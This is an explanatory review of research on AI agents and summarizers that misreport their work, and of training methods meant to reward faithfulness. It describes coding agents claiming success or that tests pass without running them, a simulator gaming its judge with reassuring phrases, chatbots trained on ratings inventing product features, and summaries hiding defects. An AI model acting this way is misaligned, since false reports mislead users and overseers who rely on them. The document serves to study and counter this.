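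The team then built a detector, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It reads the complete report and the record of the session up to that point, picks out checkable claims and compares each with the evidence, using the categories above as a guide. It has no access to what the user found out later. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

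FaithDetector flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The plain request flagged 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of these two percentages. The macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims, was 93.06% for FaithDetector and 80.42% for the plain request. Yang and colleagues caution that their annotations may share some of the detector's errors.

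Both methods could read the log, yet the plain request missed two in five of the false claims. Giving a reviewer the source is evidently not enough, as Liu and colleagues also found when people rated news summaries with the article in front of them.

### What a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the whole SWE-chat collection, 5,851 sessions with 355,942 logged actions, to measure how much of an agent's work its report mentions. A language model split each final report into separate claims. Simple rules, helped by a model where the rules failed, then matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Their measure of omission is

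$$\text{Omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{logged actions that some claim refers to}}{\text{all logged actions}}$$

The average was 0.906 over the 5,115 sessions with the necessary records, so a report mentioned about one action in eleven on average. The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of action types, such as reading, writing or running a command. Its lists averaged an F1 score of 0.202 against the real logs, which the researchers describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

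These figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so omission can't fall below $1 - 4/59$, or 0.93, for a report of that length. A reader who correctly lists four actions gets an F1 score of $2 \times 4/(4 + 59)$, or 0.13. The measured medians were 0.949 for omission and 0.143 for F1, close to what a short, honest report would get.

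Omission alone doesn't show dishonesty. The omission measure counts all actions equally, so a misleading report that lists thirty file searches but leaves out the one test that still fails scores far better than a faithful report that mentions the failed test and leaves out the searches. The omission rate was also only 1.6 percentage points lower when the work held up than when a developer later changed the agent's code.

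Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' reports with the plans the agents had stated beforehand. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a rank correlation of 0.55). This could mean that agents report what they meant to do, but part of the pattern is built into the measure. If every planned step appears in the log in the planned order, any sequence that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the report can't resemble the plan more than the log. The measure can therefore rise above zero only when the agent departs from the plan.

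They also tried to count the claims that the log didn't support, but their method failed when they checked it. A researcher reviewed 99 claims that the matching rules couldn't place and judged 63 unsupported. The model used as a judge had accepted 37 of those 63 (59%), even though it had been given the relevant actions. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched through test files but never run them. The researchers rightly draw no conclusion from the model's count, but a developer who used such a judge as a reward could end up rewarding unsupported claims.

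### Does training on approval cause this?

Neither study can answer this, because neither compares an agent before and after training, or agents trained on different rewards. The idea that rewards are responsible comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, whose annotations supplied Yang and colleagues with their challenged cases. They collected 20,574 sessions and used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of these episodes. (This is a share of complaints, so we can't compare it with the 37.24% of randomly drawn reports.)

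Between February 2025 and April 2026 the overall rate of such episodes fell, while the share that involved inaccurate self-reporting grew. Tang and colleagues suggest that current rewards may favour correct code and responses that sound complete, because honest reporting is harder to measure. They offer this only as one explanation, and the trend is weak support for it, since a share can grow simply because other problems become rarer. The growth was also not statistically significant when they analysed code-editor and command-line agents separately. All three studies draw on SWE-chat, so this is not independent evidence of the problem.

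Training on approval will produce false reports only if an agent that has failed gets a higher reward for claiming success than for admitting failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides evidence that some judges would reward agents this way. It used simulated customer-service tasks and personal-app tasks in which software checks the final state of a database, so success doesn't depend on what the agent writes. Agents claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks. On the app tasks, which older models attempted, agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failures in which they declared a result.

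Advani then had five language models judge customer-service transcripts under several sets of instructions. He scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best judge reached 0.64. When he compared false successes with honest failures, the scores fell to 0.18–0.30, so the judges were usually more suspicious of the agent that admitted failure. The worked example has the same gap between the all-clear and the warning, but Advani's judges had the full transcript.

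But Advani tested judges without training any agents on their verdicts. His judges, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also much less capable than GPT-6 Astra. In Yang and colleagues' study, which used a different task, GPT-6 Astra caught most false claims even with the plain request.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training that produced false assurances, though in a simulator rather than a coding agent. The simulator predicts what a terminal, website or tool would return in response to an agent's command. A judge model scored each prediction on five qualities and could compare it with the real output. During training, the simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions, which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. The developers responded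 by basing a tenth of the reward on automatic checks of correctness, having the judge require an exact match where the output was predictable, and passing it only the prediction itself.

This case shows that optimizing against a judge can teach a model to write reassuring text. It doesn't show that coding agents have learned to do so, because the simulator wasn't reporting on its own work. Judges also don't reward every assurance. In an experiment cited by Yang and colleagues, fixed persuasive replies with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is closer to a coding agent's work. It found that training on simple tests made wrong programs harder for people to catch, but it studied the programs themselves rather than reports about them.

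Training on user feedback could either discourage false claims or encourage them. Yang and colleagues classified 40% of user messages in their challenged cases as dissatisfied, compared with 18% of messages from other sessions. A developer who trained on these reactions would penalize the false claims that users caught and still reward the ones they missed. Advani's results on telecom tasks hint at how much checking might matter. The simulated user in those tasks could also inspect the system, and only 3% of failures came with a false claim of success. That figure rests on 15 cases in a single setting, and Advani treats the link between checking and fewer false claims as a hypothesis.

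### Other explanations

Simple error can explain the database example without reference to rewards. The agent wrote a faulty routine, overlooked the fault and described the effect it expected. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that inaccurate reports and faulty code appeared in the same session about 20% more often than chance would predict. If error is the explanation, reports should improve as agents make fewer mistakes. Error is a less convincing explanation when an agent reports "All tests pass" without having run any, though Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich think the agent may have believed even that.

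An agent may also lose track of what happened early in a long session. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.3% of all episodes to lost context, but they couldn't determine a cause from the logs for 48% of the inaccurate reports, so the true figure could be higher.

Coding agents may also report untested fixes as done because they imitate people. Language models learn from human writing, including status updates in which a programmer writes "Fixed" after trying the fix. An agent that copies the form of these messages will write "Fixed" whether or not it has tried the fix. None of these studies tests this explanation, which doesn't depend on rewarding approval. Later training might strengthen or weaken the habit.

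Sometimes the software around the model produces the false report. Two of the four agent designs in Advani's app tasks recorded "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome, so he left them out of his figures. Among the customer-service agents, the share of failures that came with a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Such a wide range on the same tasks suggests that how developers build their models matters a great deal, but the models differ in too many ways to tell which differences are responsible. In its reasoning, Qwen often explained why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

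A developer could separate these causes by training two copies of one agent on the same tasks. Graders would see only the report for one copy, and both the report and the log for the other. The developer would then count the unfaithful claims in each copy's reports.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish a *system card* with a new model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has separate evaluations for misleading users, uncritically reporting flawed results, overconfidence and lazy investigation. In its summary, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. According to the card, crowd workers also help improve Anthropic's models by selecting the responses they prefer, but it is unclear from that passage whether the workers see an agent's log.

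Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a secondhand account of Anthropic's June 2026 card, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rate as high as 65.2% suggests a test designed to tempt the model, so it probably doesn't describe ordinary work. If the comparison is right, developers can make dishonest summaries much rarer. But *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), another account of the same card, describes a review of 886 internal sessions in which Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

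All of this is about how finished models behave. It doesn't show how Anthropic scores a final report during training, or whether the grader can see the log.

### Paying for honesty separately

In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI tried rewarding a model's honesty separately from its answer. The model first answers as usual. It is then told to write a *confession* that lists what the answer was supposed to do, assesses whether it did each of those things and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

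In the worked example, a summarizer that gave a false all-clear would keep its reward of 0.959 and earn another for admitting to the crack. OpenAI researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained by misbehaving.

The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put a word count after each sentence, but some of the counts were wrong. It then wrote in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

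On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. By OpenAI's wording, this is a share of all cases, not only of those where it misbehaved. If a model misbehaved in 20% of cases, a 4.4% rate would mean it failed to confess in 22% of those.

In a second experiment, OpenAI used a weaker model, which the trained model could fool, to score both the answers and the confessions. The weak judge's scores for the answers rose while a stronger evaluator's fell, which is ordinary overoptimization. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all of its failures to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that a true account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than a coherent false one. This is encouraging, but the experiment was small, and OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. The result may not hold for a judge who sees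 only the confession and can't check its evidence.

Confessions also don't change the original answer, so a user who reads only the work report would still see the false "Done" unless the developer passed the confession on. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from models that were confused or hadn't noticed their mistake. The agent with the database routine hadn't noticed its mistake either, so it would have had nothing to confess before the user restarted the server.

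## Ways to bring the source back into the reward

Developers can let the source affect the score instead of asking the model for a second account of its work. The simplest way is to have every reviewer read the whole source, as Stiennon and colleagues' labelers did with Reddit posts, but this is expensive when sources are long. In Wu and colleagues' book project, labelers needed more than 12 hours on average to read one book. Other methods require less reading, but each leaves something unchecked.

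### Dividing the source into short pieces

Wu and colleagues' step-by-step method split each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model usually combined the passage summaries into a single one in three rounds. A labeler could read a passage in two and a half minutes and compare two summaries of it in another minute and a half.

At the lowest level, this gives the reviewer the full source text for each summary. A reviewer who judges the summary of pages 138 to 142 of the bridge inspection has those pages, so a summary that omits the crack should lose to one that mentions it. Wu and colleagues also rewarded each summary separately and did not use the reward for a later summary to train the model on earlier ones. The model therefore earned no extra reward for dropping an unpleasant detail from a passage summary to make the final one more appealing.

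Reviewers at higher levels compare a summary only with the summaries that went into it. If the summary of page 140 omits the crack, an all-clear at the next level is faithful to the text its reviewer can see, and so is every all-clear after that. Only the reviewer of the page 140 summary could have caught the omission, and labelers judged just a sample of the summaries. Even if each of the four steps had a 95% chance of keeping the mention of the crack, it would reach the final summary only 81% of the time.

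Even perfect reviewers would miss some omissions. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary. Similarly, an inspection report might record slight vibration on page 20 and a hairline crack on page 140, and a reviewer who saw only one of those pages would have no reason to flag a problem.

The labelers who had read whole books gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, and more than 15% a 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got those scores too, and were significantly better on average. The labelers complained most about confusion between characters. In one novel, a girl named Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost. In the model's summary, her friend Mo dies instead but later appears at a wedding, and labelers gave it 1.5 for accuracy. They also found major omissions,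 such as a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that never mentioned his presidency.

More training at the higher levels didn't fix this. A model trained only on the opening passages of books and their first combined summary did about as well as one trained on every level. Wu and colleagues aren't sure why, but one explanation they suggest is that poor lower-level summaries made the labels worse. Labelers agreed less when the summaries they had to judge against were incoherent.

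Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let higher-level reviewers use the lower-level summaries as an aid and check the book when something looked wrong. They didn't try this, partly because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Even without that change, a reviewer who doubts a claim in the final summary can trace it down through the levels to the original passage, but can't trace an omission this way.

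### Showing quotations

A reviewer can also check a claim by reading only the passage that supports it. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. When the model quoted an extract from a page, the software saved it as a reference, and labelers judged the final answer by its references. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a DeepMind model called GopherCite to follow each answer with one quotation. The software could restrict the quotation to exact text from a retrieved document. Both systems answered questions, but a developer could ask a summarizer for quotations in the same way.

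GopherCite's reward model received the question, the answer and the quotation, but not the rest of the document, because Menick and colleagues wanted it to score answers from the same material the human raters saw. Those raters marked an answer as supported only if the quotation convinced them that the whole answer was true. Reinforcement learning raised the share of answers that were both supported and plausible from 50% to 61% on factual questions, and from 36% to 46% on questions that needed an explanation. When the reward model was instead used to pick the best of many answers, the shares reached 80% and 67%. Raters accepted 83.5% of human-chosen answers and quotations on the factual questions. The tests were small, with 115 factual questions and 121 of the other kind.

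Exact quotation brings the source into the reward in a limited way. The model can choose any passage it likes, but it can't show one that the source doesn't contain. This helps with warnings more than with all-clears. A summarizer that reports the crack can quote page 140, while one that invents a crack has nothing to quote. Reviewers could therefore score a documented warning above an all-clear, so that reporting the crack pays, without also rewarding invented cracks. (They would still have to notice when a summarizer quoted a trivial defect and made it sound serious.)

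A short quotation can't establish an all-clear, because an all-clear means that something is absent. Menick and colleagues describe the same problem with the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. Supporting it would take a list of every president's occupations. The inspection report on a cracked bridge contains many reassuring sentences, and a summarizer can quote one to support a false all-clear.

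Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure encourages models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing". They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept whatever a question assumed. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish brings success, it answered that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought. They also worry that citations make answers look more authoritative, which could lead users to rely too much on those answers.

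A quotation can also mislead when it is taken out of context. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters accepted the answer as supported. On a set of questions designed to attract false answers, they marked 59% of GopherCite's answers as supported and plausible, but only 22% were truthful and informative. This gap overstates the problem for summarizers, because a summary has to be faithful to its source whether or not the source is true. But a quoted statement that the joints are sound might come from a part of the inspection report that describes the bridge in 1998, and a reviewer who saw only that statement couldn't tell.

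GopherCite's reward model gave low scores to many of the weak answers. When GopherCite declined to answer the 30% of questions where its best answer scored lowest, the share of good answers among those it gave rose above 90% on factual questions and above 80% on the others. A developer could send low-scoring summaries to someone who reads the source, but a summary that wrongly reports no problems and includes a convincing quotation would probably score too high to be sent.

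### Auditing at random

Another option is to have someone read the whole source for a random sample of summaries. The invented example of all-clears and warnings shows how large the sample must be. When a source contains an error, reviewers who keep their initial beliefs give a warning 0.8 and a false all-clear 0.959. Suppose an auditor checks each summary with probability $q$, always finds a hidden error, and replaces the score of a false all-clear with $-L$. Accurate summaries keep their scores. On average, a false all-clear then earns

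$$(1-q)\times 0.959 - qL$$

which is less than 0.8 when

$$q > \frac{0.159}{0.959+L}$$

If a detected false all-clear scores 0, so that $L = 0$, hiding no longer raises the expected reward once audits cover more than 16.6% of summaries. If it scores −1, the threshold is 8.1%.

Real auditors miss things. If an auditor finds a hidden error with probability $d$, the summarizer loses its approval with probability $qd$ instead of $q$, so the required rate is

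$$q > \frac{0.159}{d\,(0.959+L)}$$

and halving the chance of detection doubles it.

| Chance that an audit finds the error | Rate needed, $L = 0$ | Rate needed, $L = 1$ | Rate needed, $L = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.6% | 8.1% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 33.1% | 16.2% | 6.4% |
| 25% | 66.3% | 32.4% | 12.8% |

Detection can get worse during training. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment with the task-specific reward, the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught fell from 59% to 35%. If auditors of summaries caught errors at the same rates, the audit rate needed at $L = 0$ would rise from 28% to 47%. An automatic auditor that caught 87% of false claims, as Yang and colleagues' detector did with work reports, would need to check 19%.

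At exactly these break-even rates, a summarizer trained with the KL penalty would still hide 10% of errors, as it did before training. With $\beta$ at 0.05, $L = 0$ and perfect detection, auditing a quarter of the summaries would reduce the share of errors hidden to about 2%, while without audits it would rise to 73%. The break-even rates rise if reviewers learn that the audits work. Once reviewers trust all-clears completely, an all-clear scores 1, and the break-even rate becomes $0.2/(1+L)$, or 20% at $L = 0$.

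The summarizer may also be unable to tell whether the source contains an error. At a 50% chance of error, an all-clear is penalized half as often as it would be if the error were certain, so the audit rate has to double before a warning earns more reward on average. A bigger penalty would solve this but could make the summarizer warn too readily. With $L = 9$ and audits of 10% of summaries, a warning would earn more whenever the chance of an error was above 16%, and most warnings near that threshold would be false. Auditors therefore have to penalize false warnings too.

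At the start of the example, 30 of every 1,000 summaries are false all-clears. Auditing 16.6% of the summaries means reading 166 sources to find about five false all-clears, or 121 sources if auditors sample only from the all-clears. Later audits would find fewer because the summarizer would hide problems less often. If the developer stopped auditing for that reason, hiding problems would again earn more reward than reporting them.

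Developers can train a reward model on the audit results and use it to score the summaries that nobody audited. Stiennon and colleagues did something close to this with the Reddit posts, and the method carries the same risk of overoptimization.

### Comparing summary and source automatically

A classifier can compare every summary with its source if it can judge textual entailment, which means deciding whether one text supports another. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used one as the reward. Their classifier had 11 billion parameters and had learned from an existing entailment dataset, so they needed no new labels. The reward for summary $y$ of article $x$ was

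$$(1-\alpha)\log P(\text{supported}\,|\,x,y) - \alpha\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y|x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}$$

The first term is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the article supports the summary, and the second is a KL penalty like the one on the Reddit summarizer. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the penalty was fairly light. This reward depends on the source, so identical summaries of different articles can get very different scores.

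Roit and colleagues trained on XSum, a collection of BBC news articles in which the opening sentence serves as the summary of the rest. Earlier researchers had found that the articles supported only about 20% of these sentences, so models that imitate them learn to make things up. Roit and colleagues then had three people rate each summary of 100 test articles.

| | Supervised model | After entailment training |
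|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 94.7% |
| Supported, according to people | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| Captured the important points | 61.6% | 78.0% |
| Concise | 35.0% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 |

Human raters judged twice as many summaries to be supported as before, and comprehensibility hardly changed. But the classifier's judgments still differed widely from the raters', partly because the raters were told to answer "no" for even a slight deviation. The classifier also missed some errors, which training therefore can't remove. Raters found 39 of the 100 summaries unsupported, and in 28 of those the problem was a small added detail such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, which the article never mentioned. He had held that kind of post, and Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier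 accepts such details because they match information already stored in the model.

A summarizer can easily satisfy an entailment reward by copying from the article, and Ziegler and colleagues' summarizers satisfied their own reward that way. Roit and colleagues found only a small increase in copying. The share of summary words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%, and the copied stretches stayed short.

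Leaving things out was more common. Roit and colleagues looked at 60 cases in which the classifier's label for a summary had changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something vaguer. "Landed in Florida" became "returned to Earth". Another summary still reported that police had arrested two people after a boy's death, but omitted that the arrests were on suspicion of manslaughter. A much smaller summarizer, with 220 million parameters, went further and cut its summaries to half the length of the originals.

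This pull has a simple logical cause. If a summary makes claims $A$ and $B$, then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

so an ideal classifier never gives a lower score to a summary that drops a claim. In the bridge example, it would reject "the bridge is sound", which page 140 contradicts, but it would accept "inspectors found some surface rust". The reward stops the summarizer from denying the crack and still lets it leave the crack out.

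Omission did little harm in this experiment. Raters thought the shorter summaries captured the important points more often, probably because much of the omitted content had been made up. But the summaries were only one sentence long, so they had few facts to omit. A developer working with longer summaries would need a separate reward for coverage, and Roit and colleagues suggest combining several rewards in future work.

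Entailment training also did better than training on human approval, at least by automatic measures. On the Reddit posts, the classifier labeled 99.4% of summaries as supported after entailment training, compared with 94.6% of those from Stiennon and colleagues' summarizer. Entailment training had optimized for that classifier's score, so a separate measure based on question answering is a fairer comparison. The scores on that measure were 77.6 and 74.2. Stiennon and colleagues' summaries were about 40% longer, which gave them more room for mistakes.

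A 200-page source is harder for a classifier than a news article. Roit and colleagues mention a method that compares source and summary in blocks and combines the results. If that method looked only for a block that supports each claim, it could miss the contradiction on page 140 because a passage on page 20 calls the deck and joints sound.

### Judging once the consequences are known

Reviewers can also learn about the source indirectly, by seeing what happens to people who relied on the model. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) tests this in a simulated shop. The chatbot sees a table of features and prices for three products. The customer can't see the features and has to ask whether, for example, a television has 8K resolution. In ordinary training the customer rates the chatbot straight after the conversation, but in hindsight training the rating comes after the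 customer has decided what to buy and learned whether the product meets the requirement. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customer and simulated the outcomes.

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while customers' actual benefit fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim features that the products didn't have. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and benefit rose together. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings said two products had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight ratings correctly said none did.

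The researchers then assigned 100 people to each of the two chatbots. Benefit was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For buying a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
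| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the product | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same before they knew the outcome, so their immediate approval would have given a developer no reason to choose the better one.

The effect may carry over to summaries. After training only on the shop task, the hindsight model scored 0.51 (higher is better) on the summarization part of a benchmark for invented content, compared with 0.43 for the model trained on immediate ratings and 0.42 for the original model.

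The method works because the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by describing the product more favourably. *RLHS* argues that even an inaccurate simulator therefore removes the incentive to mislead. In the shop, the simulator could use the table of features. A simulator of the bridge would need page 140 or some other evidence of the crack, because from the summary alone it would predict that the bridge is fine. Simulated hindsight can therefore spare the reviewer from reading the source, but another part of the training process still has to use it.

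Developers can instead wait for real consequences before collecting reviewers' scores. As with audits, if exposed false all-clears score 0 in the worked example, the consequences have to expose more than 16.6% of them before reviewers give their scores. This could work for a coding agent, whose user may run the software within minutes, but a cracked joint might hold for years, long after the summarizer has finished training.

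Consequences can also make a good warning look unnecessary. If engineers repair the joint because of the summary, the bridge doesn't fail, and a reviewer who judges by results sees only the cost of the repair. The shop study had a mild version of this problem, since people who decided not to buy learned nothing more before they gave their second rating. *RLHS* also warns that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

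### Adding an opponent who has read the source

Both Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues suggest debate as a remedy for selective quotation. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge decides between them, so each model has a reason to reveal what the other left out. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael tested this with stories from QuALITY, the dataset Wen and colleagues also used.

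Two copies of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters read a story, and each defended one of two answers to a question about it. They gave their opening speeches without seeing each other's, then replied. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human judgements. It saw only the speeches and the passages the debaters quoted from the story. A debater's reward was the judge's expected confidence in its side, so training didn't use the correct answers.

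For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a "consultant," a model that defended an answer with no opponent. The answer it defended was correct half the time. This setup resembles training on summary-only approval, except that the judge also saw quotations, and the researchers describe it as a worst case of RLHF. The original GPT-4 Turbo judge agreed with even untrained consultants 72% of the time, and the researchers fine-tuned it partly to remove this bias.

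Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. Training a lone advocate made it more persuasive but brought no such improvement in the judge's accuracy. Neither judge could read the story, so this is the most direct evidence here that an opponent can change what training rewards.

Four points is a small gain, though, and much of debate's advantage over a lone advocate may come from showing the judge both cases rather than from the replies. Arnesen and colleagues also showed the judge speeches from two advocates side by side, one for each answer, neither of whom had seen the other's argument. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and a single advocate. Unlike in debate, however, the judge still didn't become more accurate as the advocates became more skilled.

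In one debate, a judge who couldn't see the source had to decide why a family in a science-fiction story was travelling together. One debater said they were missionaries and quoted a character who hoped to build up a community on the new planet. The other said they wanted to make money and quoted the grandfather's boast about a hundred million dollars. Each then accused the other of misreading the passage they had quoted. Both quotations were real, but the judge couldn't check the surrounding pages to see which reading was right.

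A summarizer's opponent could have the simpler job of reading the inspection and quoting page 140. It would earn a reward if the judge then lowered the summary's score. By the audit formula with $L = 0$, hiding errors would lower the summarizer's expected reward if the opponent exposed more than 16.6% of them. An opponent also costs much less than a human auditor, so a developer could use one on every summary.

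False accusations would cause the opposite problem. If an opponent persuaded the judge that more than 16.6% of true all-clears were false, a summarizer could earn more by inventing a warning, unless the opponent exposed invented warnings too. Arnesen and colleagues' experiment doesn't show how often either problem would occur. Their debaters argued over two fixed answers, one of them correct. A summary can mislead in many ways, and an opponent has to find the problem before it can argue about it. If the opponent also overlooks page 140, the judge hears nothing about the crack. Their judge was also a model, so the result may not carry over to people.

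### What each method checks

| Method | What it checks | What it costs | What it leaves unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short pieces | Each summary against the text it directly summarizes | Many short reviews | Facts lost at an earlier step, and patterns spread across pieces |
| Quotations | Whether a chosen passage supports a claim | A few sentences of reading per claim | Everything the model didn't quote |
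| Random audits | A sample of summaries against the whole source | Full reading of each sampled source, throughout training | Errors that auditors miss |
| Entailment reward | Whether the source supports the summary | A classifier that can read the source | Omissions, and errors the classifier misses |
| Hindsight | What happens to people who rely on the summary | A long wait, or a simulator that has the facts | Harm that comes too late, and harm that a warning prevented |
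| Opponent | Problems that the opponent raises | A second model to train and run, and the judge's time | Problems that the opponent misses or the judge can't settle |
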